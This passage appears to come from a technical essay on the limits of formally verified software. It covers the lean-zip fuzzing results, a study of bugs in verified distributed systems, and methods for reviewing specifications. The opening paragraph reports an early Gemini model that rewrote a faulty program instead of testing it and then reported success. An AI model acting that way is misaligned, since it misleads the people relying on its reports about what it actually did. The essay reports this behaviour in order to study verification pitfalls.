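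Language models sometimes replace the problem as well. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes an experiment in which an early version of Gemini was asked to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting program. The model rewrote the program without the fault, ran the test on its own version and reported success.

### When the proof holds and the product fails

Lean-zip is a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. By itself, this theorem does not rule out a compressor that leaves the data unchanged. It also does not cover a file that an attacker has built by hand, because lean-zip's compressor did not produce it.

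*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 attempt to break the library. The author removed all theorems and documentation, so that the code would not look verified, and had a Claude agent attack it. The agent completed 105,823,818 runs with 16 fuzzers over about 19 hours and found two faults.

The first was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. A crafted file of 156 bytes could set n to 2^64 − 1. The sum then wrapped round to 23, like the 32-bit counters in earlier sections. The program could then write far more data than the reserved memory could hold. This error affected every version of Lean up to that date.

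The second fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, for which nobody had written any theorems. If a file's stated size was several exabytes, lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure, and crashed. An attacker could use this to shut down a service that unpacks files. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the stated size against the file first.

The fuzzers found no memory errors in the library's own code. This is an impressive result for a compression library, but it is partly due to Lean, which prevents many memory errors even in programs without theorems. The tools also tested mainly for crashes and memory errors, so the experiment provides less evidence about whether the output was always right.

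Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found much the same pattern in larger systems. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, they examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. In more than eight months they found 16 bugs, none in the verified protocols.

Eleven of the bugs were in or around the *shim layer*, the thin, mostly unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. For example, Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged messages in a way that can lose or duplicate them. Verdi deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data. Three other bugs were in the verification tools, and one of these could make the tool report success for any program if the solver crashed.

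The last two were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The program did so anyway, but Fonseca and colleagues removed that protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. If a network delivered a request to "add 1" twice, the altered system could add 2. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of correctness did not include this guarantee, and they added a comment to the code saying so. In Chapar, an assertion in an example program repeated the condition of the `if` statement around it, so it could never fail.

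People have drawn opposite conclusions from these results. On a system safety mailing list, Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, stressed that eight months of searching had found no protocol bugs. Such bugs are common elsewhere. Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 in a year of reports on four unverified systems. Jones (2017) replied that the fair comparison is with other methods at the same cost. The study doesn't allow that comparison, because it did not measure cost and three of the four unverified systems were much larger than any of the verified ones.

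The protocol's correctness doesn't help a user whose server has crashed, but it helps the server's maintainers a great deal, because they know to look for the fault in the unverified parts. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that targets only those parts, chiefly where they meet the verified code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Lean-zip's two faults were also outside the proofs, so a team with limited time for testing should spend most of it on the unverified parts.

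### Ways to review a specification

No proof can establish that a specification matches what its author wants, because the author's wishes are not a formal statement. Someone could write a more general specification and prove that the first one follows from it, but they would then have to judge whether the general one matches those wishes. Reviewers can only search for errors, and each method misses some.

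The simplest method is to test the specification on sample answers. A specification for finding the largest number in [5, 3, 7] should accept 7 and reject 0. Vempaty and colleagues show that the condition "the result is at least 0" accepts both, so it is too weak. This method finds only the gaps that the chosen wrong answers expose, and it requires a specification that a computer can run. Wang and colleagues could not classify 303 of the 727 well-formed specifications that GPT-5.5 wrote for incorrect programs, partly because many used definitions too complex for their tests.

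If a trusted program already does the same job, reviewers can compare its behaviour with the specification. Philipp had Isabelle compute the solutions of 958 small logic programs from his specification, and all matched those of the solver clingo. Agreement is good evidence against accidental mistakes, but the two would also agree if the specification copied an error in clingo.

Mutation testing can also check specifications. If a deliberately damaged program still verifies, the specification may not cover the damaged part. Fonseca and colleagues' tool, which disables pieces of code at random, rediscovered the gap in IronFleet. This took 18 attempts on average for one function and about 8,000 for another, because several changes had to match before the program would verify again. The method can't detect a specification that contains the same mistake as the program. In the discount example,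 changing `>` to `>=` corrects the program but breaks the proof, so the wrong specification passes the test.

An independent formalisation can expose that mistake. Two writers each produce a specification from the same description without seeing the other's work, and a checker tries to prove the two versions equivalent. If one has "above 100" and the other has "100 or more", the checker will return 100 as a counterexample, and someone can ask the shop which is right. The method fails if both writers misread the description in the same way, which is more likely if they are copies of one language model.

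For a theorem from a paper, the second version is usually the paper itself. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that turns research papers into Lean proofs. Before any proving begins, a separate AI reviewer compares the Lean statement with two written versions of the theorem. The reviewer can report a mismatch but is not allowed to edit the statement. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, wants the Lean community to prepare carefully reviewed statements of well-known open problems in advance, so that everyone who claims a proof works from the same statement. In the same discussion, Timothy Chow points out that this does little for an ordinary lemma in a new paper, because no such statement exists for it and an average referee would struggle to judge whether the Lean version matches the lemma.

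Trying to prove a statement also tests it. By 2 October 2026, AI provers had proved 40 of the 50 statements that Browning and colleagues published. Those 40 are therefore not false by accident, but a proved statement can still be weaker than the theorem in the paper.

After the review, a team can freeze the specification so that nobody weakens it to finish a proof, using the safeguards described in "Asking the solver for a certificate". Freezing also preserves any mistake the reviewers missed. One specification in Philipp's system went through six independent reviews before the freeze, and four of them found faults. If someone finds an error after the freeze, the team has to correct the specification and recheck every program it had verified against the old version.
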